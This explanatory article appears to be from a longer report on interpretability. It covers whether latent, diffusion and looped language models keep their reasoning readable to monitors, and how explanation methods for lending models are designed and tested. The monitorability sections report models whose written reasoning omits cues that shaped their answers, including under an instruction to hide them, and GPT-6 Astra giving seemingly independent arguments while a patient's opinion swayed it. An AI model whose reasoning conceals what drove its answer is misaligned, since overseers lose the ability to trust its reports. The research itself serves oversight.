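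loss = answer error + λ × step error

The step error measures how badly the vector at each position predicts the corresponding token of a written solution, and λ sets its weight. With three billion parameters, LOTUS came within one percentage point of written reasoning on a standard set of arithmetic word problems. Its reasoning stage was 2.5 times faster than reasoning written as equations and 6.9 times faster than reasoning written in sentences.

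Converting the final vectors into tokens recovered most of the written steps. It also revealed valid alternative steps that were not in the training solutions, which suggests that the model had learned to do more than copy one solution.

LOTUS shows that reasoning can stay readable when it moves into vectors, but the approach requires written solutions to train on. The model also computes its answer from the vectors, not from the tokens that people read out of them. A vector could therefore carry information that its decoded tokens don't show, as in a concept bottleneck. A good test for this would be to swap one decoded step for another and check whether the answer changes to match.

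### DiffusionGemma's drafts

DiffusionGemma is based on an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which makes the two easy to compare. Between passes, it keeps a draft of 256 tokens and a vector for each position. The vector is an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the vector is 0.7 × cat + 0.3 × dog.

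Engels and colleagues calculated upper limits on opaque serial depth, counting elementary operations instead of layers:

| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, drafts unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, drafts readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle figure assumes 48 passes. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its typical depth is about a third of that.

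To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers simplified the vectors by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% at each position and spreading the remaining probability evenly over all the others. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests, so a short list of tokens and their probabilities is enough for it to work normally.

They also examined those words in responses to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest passes, more than 85% of the words matched or resembled a final word in the same position or within ten positions of it. This criterion is generous, because a common word such as "the" will often appear within ten positions by chance. But together with the first test, the result is good evidence that the drafts are mostly guesses at the final text.

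Reading each draft doesn't explain how the model got from one to the next. The researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. By the fourth pass, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three passes, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. The finished text gives the answer first, although the model settled on it only after working out the reasoning below.

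In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was a necessary step but appears only in the drafts, so people would have to save the drafts to see it.

DiffusionGemma's finished text still scored about the same as Gemma 4's on tests of how informative it was. In these tests, a second model reads a response and answers a question about how the first model behaved, such as whether a change to the prompt affected its answer. The scores were similar even though DiffusionGemma wrote less, and shorter reasoning is usually less informative. The length of the responses may partly explain the result, because DiffusionGemma writes its blocks in order and each block can build on the finished text of earlier ones.

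Engels and colleagues warn that future diffusion models may be harder to read. DiffusionGemma's design pulls the vectors it carries from one pass to the next towards those of real words. A different design, or much more training for correct answers, could weaken that link.

### Do looped and latent models reveal less?

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, studied the effect of loops on written reasoning. They used Ouro, a family of looped models that can run with different numbers of loops, and added a cue to each problem, such as a user's guess at the answer. Their score is:

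score = share of correct answers whose reasoning credits the cue / share that must be due to the cue

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the cue must then be due to the cue. If the reasoning credits the cue in 30% of all correct answers given with the cue, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Any score above 1 counts as 1.

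The largest effects appeared when the prompt included an instruction not to mention the cue. The table shows the smaller Ouro model's scores under that instruction, first with its usual four loops and then with eight.

| Problems | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five problem types, the number of loops made little difference to what the reasoning revealed. Changes in accuracy or reasoning length didn't fully explain the drops. Because the parameters stayed the same, the drops are fairly direct evidence that extra loops can make written reasoning less informative, though they come from one family of small models.

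Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no consistent difference. This comparison is weaker because the models had different training data, but the result fits the idea that total depth matters more than whether the layers repeat.

Loops may even give people something extra to read. Ouro can stop after any loop, so people can turn the vector at the end of each loop into a token. A commenter on the forum post about Astra tried this on the larger Ouro model and found that for more than 95% of tokens, every loop gave the same result. A person could concentrate on the few that changed, but many of those changes only affected the phrasing, and seeing a change doesn't show why it happened.

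In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written reasoning with continuous thoughts in models with a billion parameters. They trained the models to rely on hints so there would be enough cases to detect, then tried several ways to tell whether a hint had changed an answer.

Reading the text worked well for arithmetic, because the written calculation often didn't lead to the answer the model gave. It worked less well for common-sense questions, where a plausible argument can support almost any answer. Decoding the continuous thoughts into words and training a classifier on them did about as well as reading text for arithmetic, but not for common-sense questions. The most reliable method for both types of model was a classifier applied to activations at the answer. The task and the level of access therefore mattered more than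 whether the model reasoned in words. But such a classifier gives only a yes or no about one hint, while someone reading a written argument can notice a problem they weren't looking for.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less

In September 2026, OpenAI reported, using the same kind of tests as Engels and colleagues, that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less. Its reasoning often left out the evidence a reader needed and was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's.

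The gap largely closed on three types of test when Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, but it remained on two others. One of those two added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the information missing from the reasoning was in the answer. Even so, a reader who saw all of Astra's output generally learned less than one who saw all of Sol's.

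OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline partly to the model's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra is also partly looped, so it can't show on its own that readability falls without a change of architecture. According to the forum post on Astra's architecture, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model's hidden depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, reports OpenAI's view that the decline is mostly or entirely unrelated to the loops, but the reviewer doubts this.

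Other evidence fits OpenAI's explanation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Nanda that Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks without writing any steps, although this doesn't show whether the loops help. They also cite earlier work in which more capable models tended to produce less informative reasoning. Engels and colleagues note that recent ordinary models increasingly combine several facts in a single pass.

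Written reasoning can therefore probably become less readable without a new kind of architecture, as training teaches models to do more between one token and the next. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that designers can calculate a model's depth before training, from its architecture and intended use. This depth is an upper limit on how long a chain of reasoning the model could leave unwritten. How much it actually leaves out depends on training, so developers have to test each finished model.

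## What do people put into the explanations they design?

Developers have to test a finished model because they did not write the rules it follows. An engineer who programs a lending rule by hand can explain a refusal by stating the rule, but one who trains a lending model may not know why it refused a particular applicant, even if they can describe its architecture, the training procedure and the records used to train it. Somebody has to work out the reason from the trained model and explain it in terms another person can follow. The explanation is nearly always simpler than the model, so whoever writes it decides what to include.

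*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes the same limit and adds that listing a model's parameter values would rarely help, because many networks represent abstract properties that don't correspond to single parameters.

### Who is asking?

Zednik, a philosopher, treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person. The same lending model can be transparent to an engineer and opaque to an applicant, because they need to know different things about it. Zednik sorts these needs using four questions from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science:

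| Question | What the answer describes | Who mostly asks | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The output for each input | Staff who enter the data | These details give a risk of 0.794 |
| Why does it do that? | The patterns in the world that the model has picked up | Applicants, past borrowers, loan officers, regulators | The model links a foreign birthplace with high risk |
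| How does it do it? | The steps between input and output | Developers | A learned category similar to "foolhardy" raises the risk |
| Where does it happen? | The hardware that carries out the steps | Developers, sometimes regulators | A data centre abroad handles the application |

Zednik argues that people answer a why-question by looking at the world the model learned from rather than inside the model. In a well-known and probably apocryphal story, a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones learned to detect the weather instead, because the friendly tanks in its training photographs all stood in sunshine. The officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the output depends on clouds, but not which neurons detect them. A saliency map could reveal this dependence if the highlighted pixels looked like clouds. Zednik accepts that such maps are less useful when a network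 relies on patterns that people can't recognise.

This scheme helps a designer decide what to build, but it may divide people too neatly. Zednik thinks applicants mostly need answers to why-questions. But if a clerk enters an applicant's debt as 51 instead of 15, the applicant first needs to see what the system received, which is closer to a what-question. Rudin's estimate of data-entry errors in COMPAS suggests such cases are common.

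### Explanations as approximate models

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) compares methods such as LIME to scientific models. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Physicists know where it fails, so they can use it safely. A LIME explanation is also an approximation that holds over a limited range, but the person who receives it seldom knows the range. In the lender's decision tree, for example, LIME's slope of zero for debt was correct only for debts between 13 and 17.

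Experts who know the limits of such an approximation can use it to explore what would happen if an input changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that it is reliable for the people a decision affects. They draw on a review of research in philosophy and psychology. The review found that everyday explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another; selective, because people expect one or two causes rather than the complete list; and social, because the explainer adapts to what the listener already knows and the listener can argue back.

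Counterfactual explanations are contrastive by design. One method finds them by solving:

minimise over c, maximise over λ: λ × (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the applicant, c is an altered version of the applicant, f is the model, T is the target score, and d measures the distance between c and x. A large λ heavily penalizes missing the target, so the solution is the closest altered applicant who reaches it. Since the model itself scores c, the answer involves no approximation.

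The designer still has to choose the distance measure d. The refused applicant could reach 45 points by owing $5,000 less or earning $10,000 more. Measured in dollars, the change in debt is smaller, so the method would recommend owing less. If incomes typically differ by $20,000 between applicants and debts by $4,000, the designer could instead divide each change by the typical difference. The change in income would then be 0.5 and the change in debt 1.25, so the method would recommend earning more. Both recommendations are true, and the lender's choice of d determines which one the applicant receives.

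People can also use this freedom in bad faith, to make an unfair model look innocent.

### Can an inaccurate explanation be a good one?

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they must be wrong in some cases. Fleisher, a philosopher, defended these explanations in 2022 by comparing them to idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods that scientists put into theories. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the gas, and leaving them out makes it easier to see what does affect it. According to Sullivan's summary of the argument in *SIDEs* (2024), methods like LIME similarly simplify the model, pick out the inputs that made a difference and focus on one pattern behind the decision.

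Sullivan agrees that a falsehood isn't automatically a fault, but objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim for, not whether they succeed. Under the theory of idealization that both discuss, a distortion is acceptable only if it affects things that make no difference. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this requirement. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms.

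Sullivan suggests several ways to test an explanation, including these two:

Matching: e(x) = b(x) for every input x

Elimination: b(X without Y) = b(X) for every set Y of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant

Here b is the opaque model's decision, e is the explanation's, and X is the full set of inputs. Suppose an explanation of the lender's refusal treats only the years in the job as irrelevant. It passes the elimination test because the lender refuses either way. Leaving out those years lowers the score from 25 to 20, and the maximum credit, for four years, would raise it only to 40. If the explanation also treated income as irrelevant, it would fail, because an income of 60 would raise the score to 65.

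LIME and SHAP (the software package for Shapley values) don't pass the matching test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model almost 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiments that applied the elimination test. A looser rule would only require an explanation to pass with some minimum probability. That might be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but an applicant wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

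Sullivan also objects that the gas law works well partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false, but most loan applicants don't know enough about machine learning to do the same with an explanation of a model. Counterfactuals don't avoid this problem, because somebody has to select them from many possible ones, and the applicant may not realise that others exist.

Fleisher's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks inexact explanations are worthless, but it isn't a reason to trust any particular explanation. Each one still has to pass tests like Sullivan's.

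### Choosing a baseline

An attribution compares the actual case with a baseline, and the model doesn't determine which baseline to use. The table shows four ways to divide the refused applicant's score of 25, each using a different baseline. The numbers in brackets are income, debt and years in the job.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
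| Average applicant (48, 10, 3) | 71 | −16 | −20 | −10 | −46 |
| Zero for every input (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +80 | −60 | +5 | +25 |
| Approved applicant A (50, 15, 1) | 45 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Approved applicant B (40, 10, 1) | 45 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |

All four rows are arithmetically correct. A single year in the job subtracts ten points when compared with the average applicant but adds five when compared with zero. The same change of baseline turns income from a weakness into the applicant's greatest strength.

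Zero here represents a person with no income, no debt and no job, whom the lender would also refuse, so it isn't a neutral comparison. That row explains why the applicant did better than such a person, but the applicant wants to know why they weren't approved. An approved applicant is a better comparison for that question. However, the last two rows show that the lender could then blame the refusal entirely on income or entirely on debt, depending on which approved applicant it picked. The average applicant is a sensible default because everyone gets the same comparison, so the lender can't adjust it to suit a particular case.

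Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that zero is a sensible baseline for some inputs, such as the number of times a word appears in a document. Images are more difficult because removing a pixel means replacing it with another colour. With a grey baseline, grey pixels appear to have no effect. A blurred baseline keeps the colours but loses the fine texture, so the model appears to ignore colour. The mask token that Madsen and colleagues built into Steerling-8B avoids some of this difficulty, but only because they planned for it before training.

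A designer also has to decide how many inputs to replace at once. In the lender's decision tree, replacing debt alone lowers the predicted risk by 30 points and replacing income alone lowers it by 20. These add up to 50, but replacing both lowers the risk by only 38. The Shapley values, 24 for debt and 14 for income, do add up to 38. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare three ways of weighting such combinations and conclude that none can be said in advance to be better than the others.

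### Units, names, cut-offs and wording

Changing the units of an explanation can change its main message. Suppose the lender keeps the same model and score but reports card debt and car loans separately. The applicant owes 8 on cards and 7 on a car, and the average applicant owes 5 on each. Card debt now contributes −12 and the car loan −8, so income, at −16, becomes the largest single reason for the refusal.

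For a neural network, the units might be neurons, directions in activation space or single weights. Tigges and colleagues chose neurons and recognised that the number of meanings a neuron has can depend on what counts as one concept. They judged this mainly by each neuron's role in the model, and treated the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

The units also need names. A person could call the neuron that computes debt minus 0.3 times income "heavy debt for the income", "overstretched" or "irresponsible". Only the first describes the calculation, and the last adds a judgement of character that has no basis in the model. Zednik's "foolhardy" category is an invented example, and a real network's categories might not match any everyday word. If the names come from a list, even one as long as Atlas's 33,000 concepts, the explanation can't include any concept missing from it.

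Designers also decide how much to show. The refused applicant lost 46 points relative to the average applicant. A letter that gives only the largest contribution would mention debt, which accounts for 20 of those points. Listing every contribution of at least 15 points would add income, and lowering the cut-off to 10 would add the job.

Wording can mislead even when the numbers are right. "Your debt was too high" suggests a limit on debt, but the lender has no such limit and would have approved the same debt with an income of 50. "Your debt was $5,000 above average, which cost you 20 points" is more accurate, although the applicant still has to work out what would have been enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Lombrozo's research, in which the features people thought important depended partly on the type of explanation, such as whether it described a mechanism or a function.

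All these choices come after the lender has picked one model from the many that may fit its records about equally well.

### How data scientists misread their tools

Professionals might notice such choices better than the laypeople Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this with people who build models for a living. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then designed an exercise around six of those problems. The exercise used a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one problem, the researchers changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

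Eleven data scientists explored the model with one of two tools, which showed either the curves of an additive model or SHAP values for ordinary boosted trees. On average, they identified 2.5 of the six problems. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only four questioned the jump at 38, and one noticed that the data had three labels for federal employees.

Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted SHAP because it was popular.

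The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did take in some of what the plots showed. But they were no less confident in the explanations, and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave it a favourable rating.

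Most participants also couldn't say what the plots measured. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on plots of single predictions, and 1.9% did so on each of the other two plot types. Around half misunderstood the axis completely.

People who used the additive model read its plots more accurately than people who used SHAP, and manipulated plots made them more sceptical of the model. This supports using readable models, although one of the researchers, Caruana, helped develop these additive models. The two tools also drew different kinds of plot, which may explain part of the difference. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

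The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, and everyone worked with a single table, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. Sullivan mentions a more encouraging 2023 user study by Schneider and Vlachos, in which people could tell which inputs were relevant to a decision. Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that encourage people to think slowly and let them ask follow-up questions. Such tools would also make explanations more social in the sense Mittelstadt and colleagues describe.

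### Descriptions written by language models

Nobody has time to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so researchers began to use language models for the job. The method came from the project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) presented in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the procedure:

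1. GPT-4 reads passages in which a neuron was active and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 uses only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Here is an invented example with four tokens:

| | Snow | fell | in | Oslo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
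| Prediction from "snow" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prediction from "snow and cold places" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.58 |

The second description is too broad, so it scores lower. The first gets a perfect score even though it predicts only half the actual activation, because correlation ignores scale.

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, that the method worked worse on larger models, and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its descriptions. They also improved when the researchers trained the model being described with a different activation function, so that model's architecture affected how well the method worked.

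An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), examined the 0.6% of GPT-4's neuron descriptions that GPT-4 itself had rated best. They had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. For a neuron that is active in 100 passages, such a description would correctly pick out 50 of them, miss the other 50 and wrongly include about 28 more. The audit also found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role that their descriptions suggested. GPT-4's high ratings of its own descriptions were therefore a poor guide to their accuracy.

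Researchers soon made the method much cheaper and extended it to the features of sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open-weight model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The group also found that language models' descriptions were similar to people's.

In 2026, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons before describing them, instead of only reading examples. Text written using these descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a huge collection of existing text. The 95% accuracy reported in 2026 isn't directly comparable to the 2023 score, because it came from telling a neuron's passages apart from random text, while the 2023 score measured the strength of activation token by token.

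### What people still decide

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results on single weights depend heavily on the choice of test. On the text that the language model used to write its rules, 37.3% of the weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model passed, compared with 12.0% for the dense Pythia-70m. On the strictest test, which used ten new samples, 15.0% and 0.4% passed. The sparse model therefore looks about three times as readable as the dense one on the first test and almost forty times as readable on the strictest.

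The researchers chose the test and the pass mark. They also decided to show the language model eight tokens on either side of each place where the weight mattered. They mainly used Gemini 3 Flash but repeated their main results with three other language models, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's way of describing things.

Tigges and colleagues made similar decisions when they picked random text for comparison and set the activation levels that their descriptions had to cover. Agents could perhaps make some of these decisions, but people would need to decide what counts as a good decision. Even if an agent described every neuron in a lending network, the lender would still have to choose which few facts to put in the applicant's letter.

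## How should a method be chosen for a given model?

A lender deciding what to put in a refusal letter should start with what the applicant wants to know. If it starts with whichever explanation method came with its software, it may give a correct answer to a question nobody asked. The choice takes five steps:

1. Write down the question and who is asking it. "Why was I refused?" and "What would get me approved?" need different methods.
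2. Find out what access is available: outputs only, gradients, internal activations or control over training.
3. Identify the model family and the exact output to explain. For a tree ensemble, explain the score rather than the vote if possible.
4. Ask whether anyone can still change the model. If so, train a readable model on the same data and compare the two before looking for a post-hoc method.
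5. Decide what result would show that the explanation is wrong, and run that test before giving the explanation to anyone.

The last step is possible because a useful explanation makes predictions. If a letter names debt as the main reason for a refusal, setting the applicant's debt to the average should normally help more than doing the same with their income. If it doesn't, the lender has to correct the letter or explain what it means by "main". If no test is possible, for instance because a vendor won't score altered applications, the lender should go back to step 4 and consider another model.

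| Model family | Access needed | Suitable method | Main failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or additive model | The formula | Read each input's contribution | Correlated inputs share credit arbitrarily | Retrain on resampled records and compare the curves |
| Small tree or rule list | The rules | Follow the path for the case | Some tests on the path made no difference | Change one input on the path and rerun |
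| Tree ensemble | The trees and some background cases | Interventional TreeSHAP on the score | The answer depends on the background cases | Repeat with other background cases |
| Pretrained model for tables | Outputs | Counterfactuals or KernelSHAP | The prediction depends on which past records the user supplies | Repeat with another sample of records |
| Convolutional network | Activations and gradients | HiResCAM or Integrated Gradients | A sensible-looking map barely depends on the model | Randomise the parameters, then hide the marked region |
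| Graph network | Gradients | GNNExplainer | The subgraph is unlike the training data | Remove the marked links and rerun |
| State-space model | Activations and gradients | MambaLRP | Relevance disappears or counts twice | Add up the relevance, then run a deletion test |
| Language model with available weights | Activations, and the ability to change them | AttnLRP for words, attribution graphs for intermediate steps | The explanation leaves out part of the computation | Switch off the parts it names and test on new text |
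| Rented language model | Outputs | Remove or swap parts of the prompt | The model's written reasons omit what mattered | Run each version many times |
| Concept bottleneck | Control over training | Read each concept's contribution | Concepts carry hidden information | Shuffle the concept labels and retrain |

### Starting from the user's question

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and compiled a bank of questions that users might ask. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned this into a procedure in which a team collects questions from users, sorts them, matches each type of question to a method, and then designs and tests the result with users. The researchers tried it on a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

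Applied to the lender, the matching might look like this:

| Question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| Why was I refused? | An attribution |
| Why was I refused when my colleague was approved? | An attribution with the colleague as the baseline |
| What would get me approved? | A counterfactual |
| Which facts settle the decision whatever else changes? | An anchor |
| What if I earned $5,000 more? | A new run of the model |
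| How does the model treat debt in general? | A curve, or attributions averaged over many applicants |
| How often is it wrong? | Error rates on past borrowers |

The last question needs no explanation method, and a team that starts by choosing tools could miss this. The procedure also gives designers and engineers a shared list to work from. Its weakness is that people ask only about problems they can imagine. Few doctors would have thought to ask whether hospital staff had recorded normal heart rates as zero, but the graph showed it. Engineers therefore still need time to inspect a model without a particular question in mind.

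### Should the method depend on the model?

Model-agnostic methods still work when the model changes. If the lender replaces its boosted trees with a neural network, it can no longer use TreeSHAP, but it can still run a counterfactual search and send applicants the same kind of letter. An auditor can also use one method to compare several lenders, including those that won't reveal their models.

But these methods ignore structure that could give a better answer. For a tree model, KernelSHAP estimates with random error the values that interventional TreeSHAP computes exactly. LIME fits a straight line to an additive model's curve, when the lender could show the curve itself. And an engineer can't tell from a language model's outputs which internal step went wrong.

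A method can also become unsuitable when the model changes, even if it still runs. A sampling range that worked for LIME on a smooth neural network might miss the jump in a decision tree's output at a debt of 12. The lender should therefore repeat its checks whenever it replaces the model.

It often makes sense to use both approaches. A model-specific method can produce the explanation, and running the model on altered inputs can test it, because those runs don't depend on the explanation's assumptions.

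### When methods disagree

Designers who apply several explanation methods to the same model often get conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. They used the interviewees' ideas of disagreement to define six measures of it.

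Suppose two methods explain the same refusal, with contributions in percentage points of risk:

| Input | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +17 | +11 |
| Income | +12 | +2 |
| Years in job | −6 | +5 |
| Missed payments | +4 | +8 |
| Age of oldest account | +2 | +3 |

The first four measures below compare each method's four largest contributions, ranked by absolute value. The last two compare how the methods order a chosen set of inputs, here all five.

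| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs in both top fours | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Inputs in the same position | 2 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | Shared inputs with the same sign | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Inputs with the same position and sign | 1 of 4 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 6 of 10 |

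Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. When shown conflicting explanations, many data scientists chose the method they knew or trusted, or the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of explaining a model. The pneumonia team learned something from the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors expected.

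When two methods disagree, a designer should first check whether they are meant to measure the same quantity. If one gives interventional Shapley values and the other conditional ones, both can be correct, and the choice depends on the user's question. If KernelSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP disagree when explaining the same output with the same background cases, KernelSHAP probably needs more samples.

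If neither method is exact, the designer can settle some disagreements between them by running the model again. Method A implies that the applicant's time in the job lowered their risk compared with the baseline, while Method B implies that it raised the risk. The designer can set the other inputs in several different ways, replace time in the job with its baseline value each time, and see whether the risk usually goes up or down.

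*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reduces disagreement between explanation methods by changing the model instead of the methods. It adds a penalty for disagreement to a neural network's training, which lets the designer control how much remains. This requires control over training, and a designer who has that could often train a readable model instead. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods can make the same mistake.

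Some recent criticism applies even when methods agree. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay, describes work by three researchers in Germany who argue that the most popular methods can't establish whether a decision was wrong. In the lender's formula, for example, the refused applicant's contributions add up to −46 whether or not this person would have repaid the loan. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal also needs to see the data the lender used and how often its model is wrong about similar people.

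### One lender, three models

Suppose the lender is choosing between an additive model, a boosted tree ensemble and a language model that reads application letters. Each lets it tell people different things:

| Model | Refused applicant | Auditor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Exact contributions and a change that would have led to approval | Every curve in the model | Which curve to correct, and how that would affect every applicant |
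| Boosted trees | The main factors and a tested change | Average attributions and results for pairs of similar applicants | Interactions, and sudden jumps that may come from bad data |
| Language model | The passages whose removal changed the outcome | Results of swapping names, places or writing style in many letters | Internal features that affected the answer, if the weights are available |

The lender's original formula is a simple additive model, so the refusal letter can include the applicant's score, each input's exact contribution to it, and the $5,000 cut in debt that would have led to approval. An auditor can read the whole formula but still needs data on applicants to find out whether an input stands in for a trait such as race.

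Suppose the boosted trees give the applicant a 40% risk of default, and the lender's limit is 20%. TreeSHAP explains the log-odds, which are −0.4 for this applicant and −2.0 on average for the background cases. Debt adds 0.8, income 0.6 and time in the job 0.2. In the letter, the lender can name debt and income as the main factors, but few applicants would understand the numbers, so a counterfactual is more useful.

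Suppose a search finds that a debt of 12 would reduce the risk to 18%. The lender should also run the model with debts of 11, 10 and 9, because a boosted ensemble's predicted risk can go back up as debt falls. Otherwise, an applicant who paid off more than the letter suggested might be refused again. A lender that controls training can prevent this with a monotonic constraint, a common option in boosting software. The constraint stops the predicted risk from rising when debt falls and nothing else changes.

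Suppose the language model's output recommends refusal and lists debt as the reason. The lender runs the same letter through the model 20 times and gets 18 refusals. Removing the sentence about debt lowers the count to 17, while removing only a sentence about a recent change of job lowers it to 6. The change of job mattered much more, so repeating the stated reason would mislead the applicant. The lender should also try removing sentences together, since two sentences may make the same point.

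An auditor can test thousands of letters this way but will find only the kinds of unfairness that someone thought to test for. An engineer with access to the model's weights can look for intermediate steps, but the tools for this still miss much of the computation.

A safer design would use the language model only to copy income, debt and job history from the letter into a form. The applicant could correct the form, and the additive model would score it. This works like a concept bottleneck, because the rest of the letter can affect the score only through those entries. The lender would lose any other useful information in the letter, but it could measure that loss using data on past borrowers.

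The additive model is the sensible default for this lender. The boosted trees would have to predict noticeably better on the lender's own records to justify the extra checks.

### What European law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar refusal in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how.

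The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It also ruled that handing over the algorithm is not enough, so even a lender with a readable model has to write an explanation for applicants.

The ruling doesn't ban opaque models, and a counterfactual search works on all three of the lender's candidates. But explaining how a model used someone's data is much harder when the data are a whole letter than when they are three numbers.

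A company can't refuse to explain just because the answer contains trade secrets. It has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. SmarterArticles adds that under a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role in the decision. A lender that buys its scores should therefore choose a vendor that can explain them.

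The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes further. SmarterArticles reports that borrowers can ask for an explanation of a credit assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision. These rights apply whenever an assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer signs every refusal. The officer has to be able to find mistakes, which favours a model simple enough to recalculate. The apartment-price experiments suggest that the officer may also need a warning about unusual cases.

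*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

The date from which Article 86 applies to lenders is unclear. A timeline by the privacy think tank FPF (2026) shows that an amendment postponed the requirements for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the amendment postpones only some obligations and leaves the Act's general start date unchanged. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, those sections include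 the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a lender might argue that the right has no effect yet.

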